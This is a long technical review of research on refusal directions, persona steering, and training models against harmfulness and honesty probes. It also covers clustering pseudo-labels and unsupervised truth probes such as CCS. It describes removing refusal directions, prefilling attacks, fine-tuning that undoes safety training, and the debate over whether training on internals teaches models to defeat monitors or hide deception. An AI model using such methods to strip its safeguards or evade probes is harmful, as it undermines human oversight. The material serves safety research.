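Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a fixed refusal direction with a recomputed one in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. Their method, DeepRefusal, also removes a refusal direction during training, at randomly chosen layers and token positions, but it computes the direction once. They pick it from many candidates, requiring that adding it makes the model refuse harmless prompts and removing it stops the model refusing harmful ones. When they tried recomputing the direction during training, they found it "very unstable" and seldom able to meet both criteria.

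They compared three versions on Llama-3-8B. The figures are again the percentage of harmful requests answered.

| Direction used in training | Trained model's direction removed | Original model's direction removed | A prompt-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, frozen | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| One per layer | 77.4% | 74.5% | 0.4% |
| Recomputed | 75.8% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

The frozen direction did far better than the recomputed one, but recomputing may not be the only cause. The recomputed version followed ReFAT, which uses a separate direction for each layer, and in the second row separate directions alone were enough to ruin the first two results. Separate directions can't explain the last column, where only the recomputed version failed. The comparison covers just one model, and the recomputed version's 76% is hard to reconcile with the 10% that Yu and colleagues reported for ReFAT on a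 similar test of the same model. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left ReFAT out of their own comparison because it has no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

Coalson and Hong recompute the direction in each of ten training rounds. They search the current model for a new direction that controls refusal, then train the model to refuse with that direction and all the earlier ones removed. Across five models and six kinds of test, the average rate of harmful answers was 1.6%.

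They also tried removing only the newest direction in each round. When they later removed all ten directions from a Llama-3-8B model trained this way, the rate rose from 0% to 97%. With the full method, it rose only to 1%. Their explanation is that a model can return to an earlier direction once training stops removing it. ReFAT also removes only the latest direction, so it may have the same weakness.

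### Methods that compute the direction once

CASAL (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. It samples ten answers to each question and labels the question known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. It then takes the difference between the two groups' mean activations at one layer. It adds α times this difference to each unknown question's activation, and subtracts the same amount from each known question's, to get the targets. It stores these targets and trains only that layer to produce them, using squared error as the loss. Hallucination fell by about 30–40% on several sets of short factual questions.

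Storing the targets gives training a fixed end point. If the group means are 5 apart and α is 0.5, the targets move each group 2.5 away from the other, so a layer that reaches them doubles the gap to 10. Recomputing the targets from the new activations would double the gap again to 20, then to 40. Each refresh would multiply the gap by 1 + 2α, as in the one-weight loop with c above 1.

Preventative steering also uses a frozen direction, called a persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is the difference in mean activation between responses that express a trait, such as sycophancy, and responses that express its opposite. The developer adds the vector to the activations while fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the trait, and stops adding it afterwards.

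Adding a trait's vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning can prevent the model from learning the trait. Suppose the model's activation along the vector is 1 and an activation of 3 would best fit the training data. Ordinary training raises the activation by 2. If the developer adds 4, the total is 5, so training lowers the model's own contribution by 2, from 1 to −1. Once the added vector is removed, the trait is weaker than before training.

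*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured this push for an "evil" persona in Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation was 0.012 without steering and −0.021 with it, so the push had reversed. After training on strongly "evil" data, the trait scored 33 out of 100 with steering and 92 without. The example also predicts that the loss is lowest when the added amount exactly matches what is needed to fit the data, which is where the push changes sign. In the paper's measurements, the lowest loss and the sign change occurred at nearly the same steering strength.

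The reversed push is only part of the explanation. In a shorter run, Grant and colleagues deleted the gradient's component along the vector while still adding the vector to the activations. The trait score rose from 24 to 43 but stayed well below the undefended model's 90. Steering also reduced hallucination only slightly, from 99 to 86.

A frozen direction can also affect more than the trait it is named after. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used a hallucination vector on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 72% to 4%, while hallucination stayed above 70%. The other two models showed the same pattern. This may be partly because the hallucination data weakened refusal and the vector counteracted that. But the vector affected refusal as well as hallucination, and freezing it kept both effects.

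### When a frozen direction goes stale

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) finds that the refusal direction drifts sharply early in fine-tuning and more slowly later, which supports the concern behind ReFAT's refreshes. Its method constrains the model instead of updating the direction. It penalizes changes in how far the training examples' activations lie along the refusal direction. A strong penalty can make the new task harder to learn.

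How much drift matters depends on what the developer does with the direction. Suppose the line between two group means has turned 30 degrees away from the frozen direction. The means' scores on the frozen direction still differ by 87% of the full gap (the cosine of 30 degrees), so the direction remains useful for measuring. But removing it leaves half of the gap in place (the sine of 30 degrees), which the model can still use. Methods that remove a direction therefore need it to be much more accurate than methods that only measure along it. This makes the success of DeepRefusal's frozen direction more surprising, and suggests either that the direction drifted little or that exact removal wasn't necessary.

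Several results suggest that a direction can survive fine-tuning, but *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the layer at which refusal is found can move. In a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on medical data, adding the original model's direction at the new layer lowered one rate of harmful answers from 18.4% to 10.8%, though another rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. So the old direction still had some effect, but a developer who had also kept the original layer would have applied it in the wrong place.

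The clearest case comes from reinforcement learning. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model write answers while adding different amounts of one fixed vector to its activations, for example one that makes explanations more expert. Training rewarded correct answers and larger amounts of the vector. With the same vector applied, successive checkpoints gave steadily more expert answers. The vector therefore kept working, but the training method may be the reason, because every update rewarded answers written with the vector added. The result may not hold when training pushes the model to stop using a direction, as ReFAT does.

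In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) freeze a direction computed as the difference between a model's mean activations on correct and incorrect answers. When all the model's attempts at a problem are wrong, reinforcement learning has no basis for favoring one over another, so they rank the attempts by their scores on this direction. They argue that recomputing it would require more computation and make the target move as the model changes. The frozen direction improved Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 81.8% to 84.5%, but gave no consistent gain on programming. Like Yu and colleagues, they didn't compare frozen and recomputed directions.

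Supervised experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest one reason why a direction can stay accurate. When they added a frozen vector to the activations during training, the change the model learned was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of about −0.05. Training without the vector moved the activations partly along it. Adding the vector already shifts the activations in that direction, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn the same shift.

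### What a recomputed direction follows

Recomputing a direction updates it to match the model's current activations on the two sets of prompts, but the result doesn't necessarily match the concept that the developer chose the sets to represent. The direction is a difference in means, so it includes everything that separates the sets on average. ReFAT's harmful prompts are requests and its harmless ones come mainly from a collection of general conversations, so the sets may also differ in topic, length and style.

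Suppose one coordinate of the activation represents harm and another represents style, and the group means differ by 4 in harm and 1 in style. Style then accounts for 1/17, or about 6%, of the squared length of the direction between the means. If training shrinks the difference in harm to 0.5 and leaves style alone, style's share rises to 80%. The software still labels the recomputed direction a refusal direction, though it now mostly measures style. A direction frozen at the start would still mostly measure harm.

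Training can also create such a difference. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced the refusal direction of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, largely to the first words of the refusals in its training data. Those refusals tend to begin in the same few ways, which concentrates the learned change in a few directions. More varied openings spread the change across more directions and made refusal harder to remove. ReFAT computes the direction at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, and trains on written refusals. Its recomputed direction could therefore come to represent a particular opening phrase more than a judgement that the request is harmful, although nobody has tested this.

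If training makes the two means identical, any measured difference between them comes from chance differences between the 64 sampled prompts. Scaling this noise to length 1 makes it as long as a meaningful direction. Removing it does little damage, because a random direction carries almost none of the information in a large activation, and ReFAT would become ordinary refusal training. Adding it would be worse, because a method that adds a fixed multiple of a length-1 direction would change the activations by as much as before, but in a meaningless direction.

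## Does refitting a probe keep it useful as a training signal?

A developer can fit a probe to detect harmful text from a model's activations, then use the probe's score as the loss when training the model. Training can lower the score without improving the model's behaviour, so a falling score doesn't show that the model has become safer. Refitting the probe as the model changes might keep the score informative.

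*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests this most directly, because the only safety training in its experiments comes from probes. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an abstract from an ICML 2026 workshop, describes the same three ways of handling the probe and the same main findings. It appears to be an earlier version, so the two count as one study.

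### How the probe and the model take turns

The harmfulness experiments start from two models that readily answer harmful requests. One is Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse, and the other is a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal direction. The researchers fit the first probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public collection in which people marked answers as safe or unsafe. Every token in an answer gets that answer's label. Training then repeats four steps, up to 50 times:

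1. The model writes answers of up to 256 tokens to 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts.
2. The software reads the activation at each answer token in layer 19, and the probe scores it.
3. The software updates the model to lower the scores, treating the probe as a constant.
4. It runs the 1,500 labelled answers through the updated model and fits the probe to their new activations.

The loss in step 3 is

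average of max(0, 1 + z) over the answer tokens + β × KL(original model ‖ current model),

where z is the probe's score. The first term, called a hinge loss, stops pushing on a token once it scores −1 or lower. The second term penalises the model for moving away from the original, but only on ordinary instructions with harmless answers. It protects the model's general abilities without protecting its old answers to harmful requests. The weight β is 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral.

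The three versions of the method differ in step 4. The first keeps the probe frozen and skips this step. The second continues fitting the probe from its current weights, with 2,000 fitting steps per model update if it is a single linear probe. The third discards the probe each time and fits a new one from scratch.

Step 4 uses new activations but keeps the original answers and labels. The labels therefore give the probe a fixed reference, which is missing from loops where the probe also labels its own data.

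The four activations in the earlier example had an average loss of 1.75 before training. Suppose drift lowers every score by 4.1. All four scores are then −1 or below, so the loss is zero, although the two groups are as far apart as before. Refitting changes the offset from −4.5 to −0.4, which moves the cut-off back to the midpoint between the groups. The scores return to their old values, and the loss returns to 1.75.

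Once the probe has been refitted to the model's current activations, a shift that affects the labelled answers and the model's new answers equally no longer lowers the model's loss. The probe's fitting loss is zero when the labelled harmful answers score at least 1 and the harmless ones at most −1. The model's loss is zero when its new answers score at most −1. Both losses can be zero only if the model represents its new answers differently from the labelled harmful ones. It can do this by no longer writing harmful answers, but the loss doesn't specify what it should write instead.

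### Frozen and refitted probes compared

The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how much an answer helps with a harmful request. In the frozen runs, the probe loss went to zero while the average score on 100 harmful prompts stayed above 0.40. The table gives scores on 40 other prompts. For each run, the researchers considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability, and chose the one with the lowest score on the first 100 prompts.

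| Model and detector | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Refitted from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

A group of 16 probes flags a token if any probe in it does. In every row, refitting lowered harmfulness much more than freezing. It is unclear whether a refit should start from the old weights or from scratch, since each did better in one of the Llama rows. Small differences also mean little, because a second evaluation of the Llama model with a continuously updated linear probe, on the same 40 prompts, gave 0.35 instead of 0.22.

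The refitted linear probes ended up as much as 90 degrees from where they started. Probes can differ this much even when the model hasn't changed, so the rotation doesn't show that harmfulness moved to an entirely new direction. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten probes to different samples of the same data from one model. The average cosine between them was 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many different directions can separate the same two groups.

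The frozen runs provide better evidence of drift, since the average scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together while the two groups stayed separable. Probes can also become outdated when the model isn't trained against them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a coding reward lowered a frozen probe's performance from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe's to 0.792.

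Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on labelled answers without a probe. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. With 750 pairs from BeaverTails, DPO brought Mistral down to 0.15 and Llama to 0.52, so the continuously updated probes did better with a similar number of labelled answers. With 5,000 pairs, the two approaches gave Mistral about the same balance of safety and general ability. The advantage of reading activations may therefore be that it needs fewer labels.

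The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, and probes at 16 layers. The probes' labels came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive answers. In the MASK test, the model says what it believes when asked plainly, then answers again under pressure to say something else. Its honesty score is how often the second answer doesn't contradict the first. This score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes, and 0.75 with 16 linear probes.

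These figures probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the checkpoint that scored highest for honesty on the same 100 prompts used for the reported results. The published results also include no frozen probe for honesty, so they show that training against updated probes can make this model more honest, but not that the updating was necessary.

### What the trained models write

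Models trained against harmfulness probes rarely refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses from the chosen checkpoints with continuously updated probes. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, it wrote an introductory line, then counted from 1 to 61. Other answers, such as a program with a placeholder where the harmful code should be, resemble compliance but contain nothing usable.

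A large share of responses, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text, so the workshop abstract's phrase "natural refusals" describes the recipe better than it describes the counted responses. The loss allows disrupted text because something like a row of numbers doesn't resemble the labelled harmful answers, and the KL term doesn't apply to harmful prompts. StrongREJECT also gives disrupted text a low score because such text doesn't help anyone do harm, so part of the improvement in the table is a loss of coherence.

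The damage seems mostly limited to harmful requests. The trained models refused at most 6% of 250 safe prompts, and the models trained for honesty wrote coherent answers, such as an explanation that *T. rex* was real in response to a request for an article claiming it was a hoax.

Models trained against probes resist some attacks well. One attack begins the model's answer with a phrase promising step-by-step instructions. Under this attack, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its normal refusal training, scored 0.59, while the model trained against 16 continuously updated probes scored 0.07. A second attack, removing refusal directions, raised the original model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. It changed the scores of the models with continuously updated probes by at most 0.07, because these models had hardly learned to refuse. The scores of three of the four models trained against probes refitted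 from scratch rose more, by 0.18 to 0.22.

However, ordinary fine-tuning undid the safety training. The researchers trained four of the safer Llama models on 400 harmless conversations each. The score of the model trained against 16 continuously updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and the other three also lost their safety gains. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed, going from 0.11 to 0.12. One untested explanation is that probe training made only a small update to an unsafe model, which further training easily overrides. A developer would have to do this kind of safety training last, or repeat it after every later round of fine-tuning.

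### Whether the property stays readable

Refitting could in principle train a model to have no readable representation of harm. The hinge loss mainly pushes activations that the probe scores as harmful toward the harmless ones, and each refit changes the direction of the push. If activations could move freely, the gap between the two groups would keep shrinking, as θ does in the one-weight loop with c = 0.8, until no probe could separate them.

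Linear probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty after 50 updates. After training with continuously updated probes, a fresh linear probe at the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, against 0.88–0.89 on the original models, and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, against 0.99. The largest declines for harmfulness, of 0.02 to 0.03, came with the groups of 16 probes and were the same size when those probes stayed frozen. With a single probe, continuous updating left Mistral 0.01 lower than freezing did and made no difference for Llama. Continuous refitting therefore made detection hardly any worse than freezing did, but refitting from scratch made harmfulness harder to detect in some later layers.

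Fresh probes read harmfulness just as well in the frozen runs, where the models kept answering harmful requests, so a successful probe is not evidence that a model behaves well. The main test used held-out BeaverTails answers, so it shows only that the trained model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text in other models' answers. A developer monitoring the trained model would need the probe to work on that model's own answers, which may look quite different. In one dessert recipe by the trained Llama model, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* treats this as evidence that the concept is still detectable, but the probe may just have been reacting to the word.

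Honesty probes have a similar limit. After training, a fresh probe scored only 0.69–0.72 on the MASK prompts, which were used to measure the behavioural improvement, despite the near-perfect scores on Liars' Bench. The score on the original model was already only 0.73, so training did little to cause the weakness.

Training a detector and a model together can also keep information readable in the model's activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) trains a model jointly with small linear classifiers that use its activations to predict facts about the text, such as whether certain words appear in it. The model thus learns to keep those facts readable. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, new probes fitted after this training detected the chosen words with an AUROC of at least 0.95 for sets of 8 or 64 words, compared with 0.77–0.80 without it.

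The targets in that experiment come from the text, outside the model's activations. Dingeto also trained activations to match their own reconstructions in a small artificial setting. This removed information at every strength tested, and fresh probes couldn't recover it. A reconstruction keeps only part of an activation, so making the activation more like it discards the rest. The contrast supports the view that fixed labels matter as much as frequent updates.

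Training can fail even with external labels. With 512 rare words, the classifiers achieved a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent. Dingeto found the problem only by fitting a new probe that wasn't used in training and couldn't read any of the words. Giving equal weight to the present and absent cases fixed the problem.

### Probes that read the original model

Refitting keeps a probe matched to a model as it changes. A developer can instead run the probe on a copy of the original model, which training doesn't change, so the probe stays matched without refitting. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses this second approach to reduce hallucination, while Wehner and Fritz compare methods of both kinds for reducing toxicity.

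| Method | Activations that the probe reads | Source of labels | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, harmfulness | Current model's | People | Loss |
| Wehner and Fritz, penalty | Current model's | Text classifier | Loss |
| Wehner and Fritz, preferences | Original model's, once | Text classifier | Choice of preferred answers |
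| Prasad and colleagues | Original model's, throughout training | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | Reward |

Wehner and Fritz trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that had no safety training. In the first method, they trained it to predict toxic online comments and added a penalty to the loss based on a frozen probe's estimate of how toxic the model's activations were. Training raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38% without the probe and to 35% with it. The difference is three responses out of 100 in a single training run, so the penalty may have had no effect. Making the penalty a thousand times stronger didn't reliably help.

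For the second method, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and the probe picked the least and most toxic of each five. DPO then trained the model on these pairs. The probe was used only before training began, so drift couldn't affect the target. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier picked the pairs. The same classifier had supplied the labels for training the probe, so the probe was unlikely to beat it.

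Surprisingly, a newly trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.926 after DPO with the probe's choices, but only 0.770 after DPO with the classifier's choices. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. That explanation is incomplete, because in both cases the model trained only on pairs of texts and no gradient passed through the probe. Any real difference must come from which texts the two detectors chose. The difference may also be due to chance, since Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and describe the results as noisy.

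Prasad and colleagues keep their probes in use throughout training. Their Gemma-3-12B model writes a long factual answer, and a first set of probes flags claims that may be false. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction succeeded, and reinforcement learning uses that estimate as a reward. These reward probes read the activations of the frozen original model as it processes the trained model's text, so the trained model can change its score only by writing something different.

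A frozen copy doesn't guarantee good text, since some strange sequence of words might still score well. Prasad and colleagues therefore have the original model score the text on whether it is legible and whether it is on topic, and multiply the probe's score by both scores. Broken text then earns little reward, whatever the probe's score. The harmfulness loss has no such term, which may be one reason it produced so much disrupted text.

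The headline 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the full system, which includes more than the trained model. The trained model alone hallucinated 10% less. Inserting its retractions and corrections into the answer as it wrote accounted for another 35 points, and the claims that these directly resolved accounted for the other 13. The full system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to pick one. With the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, the original model already hallucinated roughly 30% less.

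Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search, which supplied the probes' labels. The probes also still worked on the student. When Prasad and colleagues used the trained model's activations instead of the original's to choose among the 32 candidates, the success rate hardly changed. One would expect this if training puts no direct pressure on the activations that the probe reads. However, they didn't train a student whose own activations determined the reward, so they didn't measure the benefit of the frozen copy.

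Using the copy removes some of the reason for using a model's own activations. The copy's activations show how the original model represents a text, but not whether the current model believes what it is writing. This makes the copy similar to an ordinary reward model, which scores text with a small readout on top of a separate network.

### The dispute over training on internals

Some researchers think developers should not use probes in training at all. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argued that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on how it produced that output or on what their analysis tools find. *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* (2025) quotes his argument that training on an analysis tool teaches the model to defeat it. The developer then can no longer see the model's reasoning just when it matters most. Mowshowitz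 was writing about models' written reasoning, but his rule covers probes too.

The dispute over the rule became practical when Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues work, made such training part of its programme. Goodfire's *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of data. Critics objected. Neel Nanda (2026) defended the research in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, without endorsing its use in the most advanced models.

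Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that whether a model's internals are a worse proxy than its outputs is an empirical question. Internals might let developers specify things that outputs can't show, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected a test. He also thinks a probe only has to be harder to defeat than the desired behaviour is to learn, because gradient descent tends to find the easiest way to reduce a loss. Prasad and colleagues interpret their results similarly, but add that more training could change which is easier.

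The objection Nanda takes most seriously is that interpretability should be kept out of training, like a test set, so that it can still give an unbiased measurement of the model. He replies that interpretability includes many tools, so losing linear probes might leave others intact, and that nobody has yet shown it to be reliable enough for this role. One commenter on his post argued that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because companies tend to use whatever works unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour, and by then the independent check may be gone.

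Nanda expected regular refitting to make probe training more effective but also to produce models that are hard to probe. By contrast, he thought one could probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one. The harmfulness experiments support the first prediction. They don't support the second for continuously updated probes, though 50 updates to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters are a weak test of what a long training run would do. Some later layers did lose readability when probes were refitted from scratch, which is the kind of change he feared.

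The remaining disagreement is mostly about traits that don't show in a model's outputs. The researchers could tell that their frozen probes had failed because StrongREJECT measured harmfulness from the answers. A developer may have no equivalent measurement for a trait such as hidden deception, where the argument for training on internals is strongest. A fresh probe is an imperfect substitute because it typically relies on the same kind of labelled examples as the probe used in training and can share its mistakes.

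## What if the labels come from the model too?

In the probe experiments, human labels tied each refitted probe to harmfulness. Some methods use no human labels and take both the classes and the activations from the model. In image and speech models, these methods sort activations into groups and train the network to predict those groups. In language models, they usually look for a set of answers that agree with one another.

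### DeepCluster and HuBERT

A network with random weights already separates images a little. A classifier fitted to the activations of one such network picks the right ImageNet class 12% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. DeepCluster, which Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, builds on this weak signal:

1. The software runs all 1.3 million images through the network and sorts the activations into k groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the middle of its group.
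2. It trains the network for one pass through the data to predict each image's group number from a randomly cropped and flipped copy.
3. It discards the groups, sorts the new activations and repeats, 500 times in all.

The loop has two trivial solutions. In the first, groups empty until every image is in the same one, which the network can predict perfectly. To prevent this, the software refills an empty group by splitting a non-empty one in two. In the second, the groups become very unequal. If 901 of 1,000 images are in one group and the other 99 groups have one image each, a network that always predicts the big group is right 90.1% of the time. DeepCluster therefore draws training images evenly from all the groups, so always predicting the big group would be right only 1% of the time.

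As training went on, the groups matched ImageNet's true classes more closely and became more stable. Many images still changed groups at every pass, but this didn't harm training. Human labels played a small part, because Caron and colleagues chose settings by testing the network on a labelled task. The network did best on that test with 10,000 groups, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to speech in a few long rounds. In the first round, the software sorts short slices of sound into 100 groups by standard acoustic features, without a network. It then hides stretches of each recording and trains a network to predict the groups of the hidden slices from the surrounding sound. In the second round, it sorts the network's activations into 500 groups and trains on those. The group labels stay fixed throughout each round and vary from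 slice to slice, so a constant output would give a high loss.

Hsu and colleagues compared the groupings by training a network on each for 100,000 steps and then fine-tuning it on ten hours of transcribed speech. The middle column gives the fraction by which knowing a slice's group reduces uncertainty about which speech sound the slice contains.

| Source of the groups | Uncertainty removed | Word error rate |
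|---|---|---|
| Acoustic features | 24% | 17.9% |
| First-round network's activations | 64% | 11.9% |
| Second-round network's activations | 70% | 10.8% |
| System trained with transcripts | 81% | 10.4% |

The table overstates the gain from regrouping, because the later networks also benefit from the training of the earlier ones. Including that training, the second row's result took 350,000 steps and the third row's took 750,000. A network that kept training on the acoustic groups reached an error rate of 12.3% after 400,000 steps and 11.7% after 800,000. So for a similar number of steps, regrouping lowered the error rate by about 0.4 percentage points in the second row and 0.9 in the third.

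Much of what HuBERT learns comes from predicting the hidden stretches of audio. When Hsu and colleagues trained it to predict the groups of only the slices that weren't hidden, the error rate with acoustic groups was 96%, because the network could copy the grouping rule. To predict hidden slices, the network has to learn which sounds tend to follow which, and that information comes from the recordings.

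### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

In the first-round HuBERT network, the last few layers separated speech sounds much worse than the middle ones. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the last layers had learned to copy errors in the first round's groups. For the second round, they grouped activations from the sixth of the twelve layers.

The same problem affects pseudo-labelling, in which a classifier trained on a few labelled examples labels many more and then trains on its own labels. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 examples, 100 of each of ten kinds, with 80% accuracy. Its 200 errors could be scattered, with 20 in each kind, or systematic, with every example of two kinds labelled wrongly. Suppose also that the next classifier learns one rule for each kind.

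| | Scattered errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels before training | 80% | 80% |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correct labels after training | 100% | 80% |

With scattered errors, correct labels outnumber wrong ones 80 to 20 in every kind, so the new classifier learns the right rule for all ten kinds. With systematic errors, it learns the wrong rule for two of them, and later rounds repeat the mistake with more confidence. The loss is misleading here because it is lower in the run with systematic errors, which doesn't improve. No rule can predict scattered errors, so they keep the loss from falling below a certain level.

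A large network can also memorise individual labels, and then even scattered errors survive. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) that a network trained with simple pseudo-labelling overfits to its own wrong labels, an effect known as confirmation bias. They reduced it by training on blends of two images and their labels, and by including a minimum number of examples with true labels in every batch.

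The example suggests why that minimum helps. If one kind has 100 wrong pseudo-labels and five true labels, the true labels can outweigh the wrong ones only if each true label appears more than 20 times as often as each wrong one. With fewer true labels, each would have to appear even more often. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become scarcer.

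### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out, without using any labels, whether a language model represents a statement as true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains only a probe and leaves the model's weights alone. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

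The software turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation for each. The probe converts each activation into a probability that the statement is true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement, the loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence and is zero when at least one probability is zero. Either term alone can be minimized by a useless solution.

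| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe that assigns 0.5 to every statement is perfectly consistent, but the confidence term adds 0.25 to its loss for each question. If the probe gives both statements in a pair the same probability, its lowest possible loss is 0.20, at 0.4 each. A loss near zero requires a probability near 1 for one statement and near 0 for the other.

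The probe could call every "Yes" statement true and every "No" statement false. The software prevents this by first subtracting the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" activations and the average "No" activation from the "No" activations. The probe's scores, before conversion to probabilities, then have the same average in both groups, so they can't all be positive in one and all negative in the other.

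The last two rows of the table have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy, so they used the test labels for this one choice. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with their answers split evenly between the two options, gave 67.2%, and a probe fitted with labels gave 83.7%.

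CCS also stayed accurate with misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers before the real question, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the probe detected something other than what the model was about to write.

### Other features that fit the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that the loss isn't specific to truth. Their proof works for any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't, then the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

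They also prove that reversing a probe's answers on any subset of questions leaves a symmetrical version of the loss unchanged. With 20 questions, more than a million sets of answers therefore have the same loss.

These proofs don't show that training would find such a probe. A linear probe can't express most arbitrary features, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which features are prominent in the activations. So they tested CCS on movie reviews, which it can normally sort into positive and negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word instead.

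In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the final word of the statement matched the word in Alice's opinion. Either way, a probe fitted with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations did contain that information.

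The consistency term may contribute little even when CCS succeeds. Principal component analysis (PCA), which just finds the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most, gave similar answers. CCS may therefore work when truth happens to be the most prominent difference left after the subtraction.

### Labels chosen for coherence

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable, which means that it can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set is

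α × (sum of log P(label | its example and all other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions),

where α is usually between 20 and 50. The search starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels.

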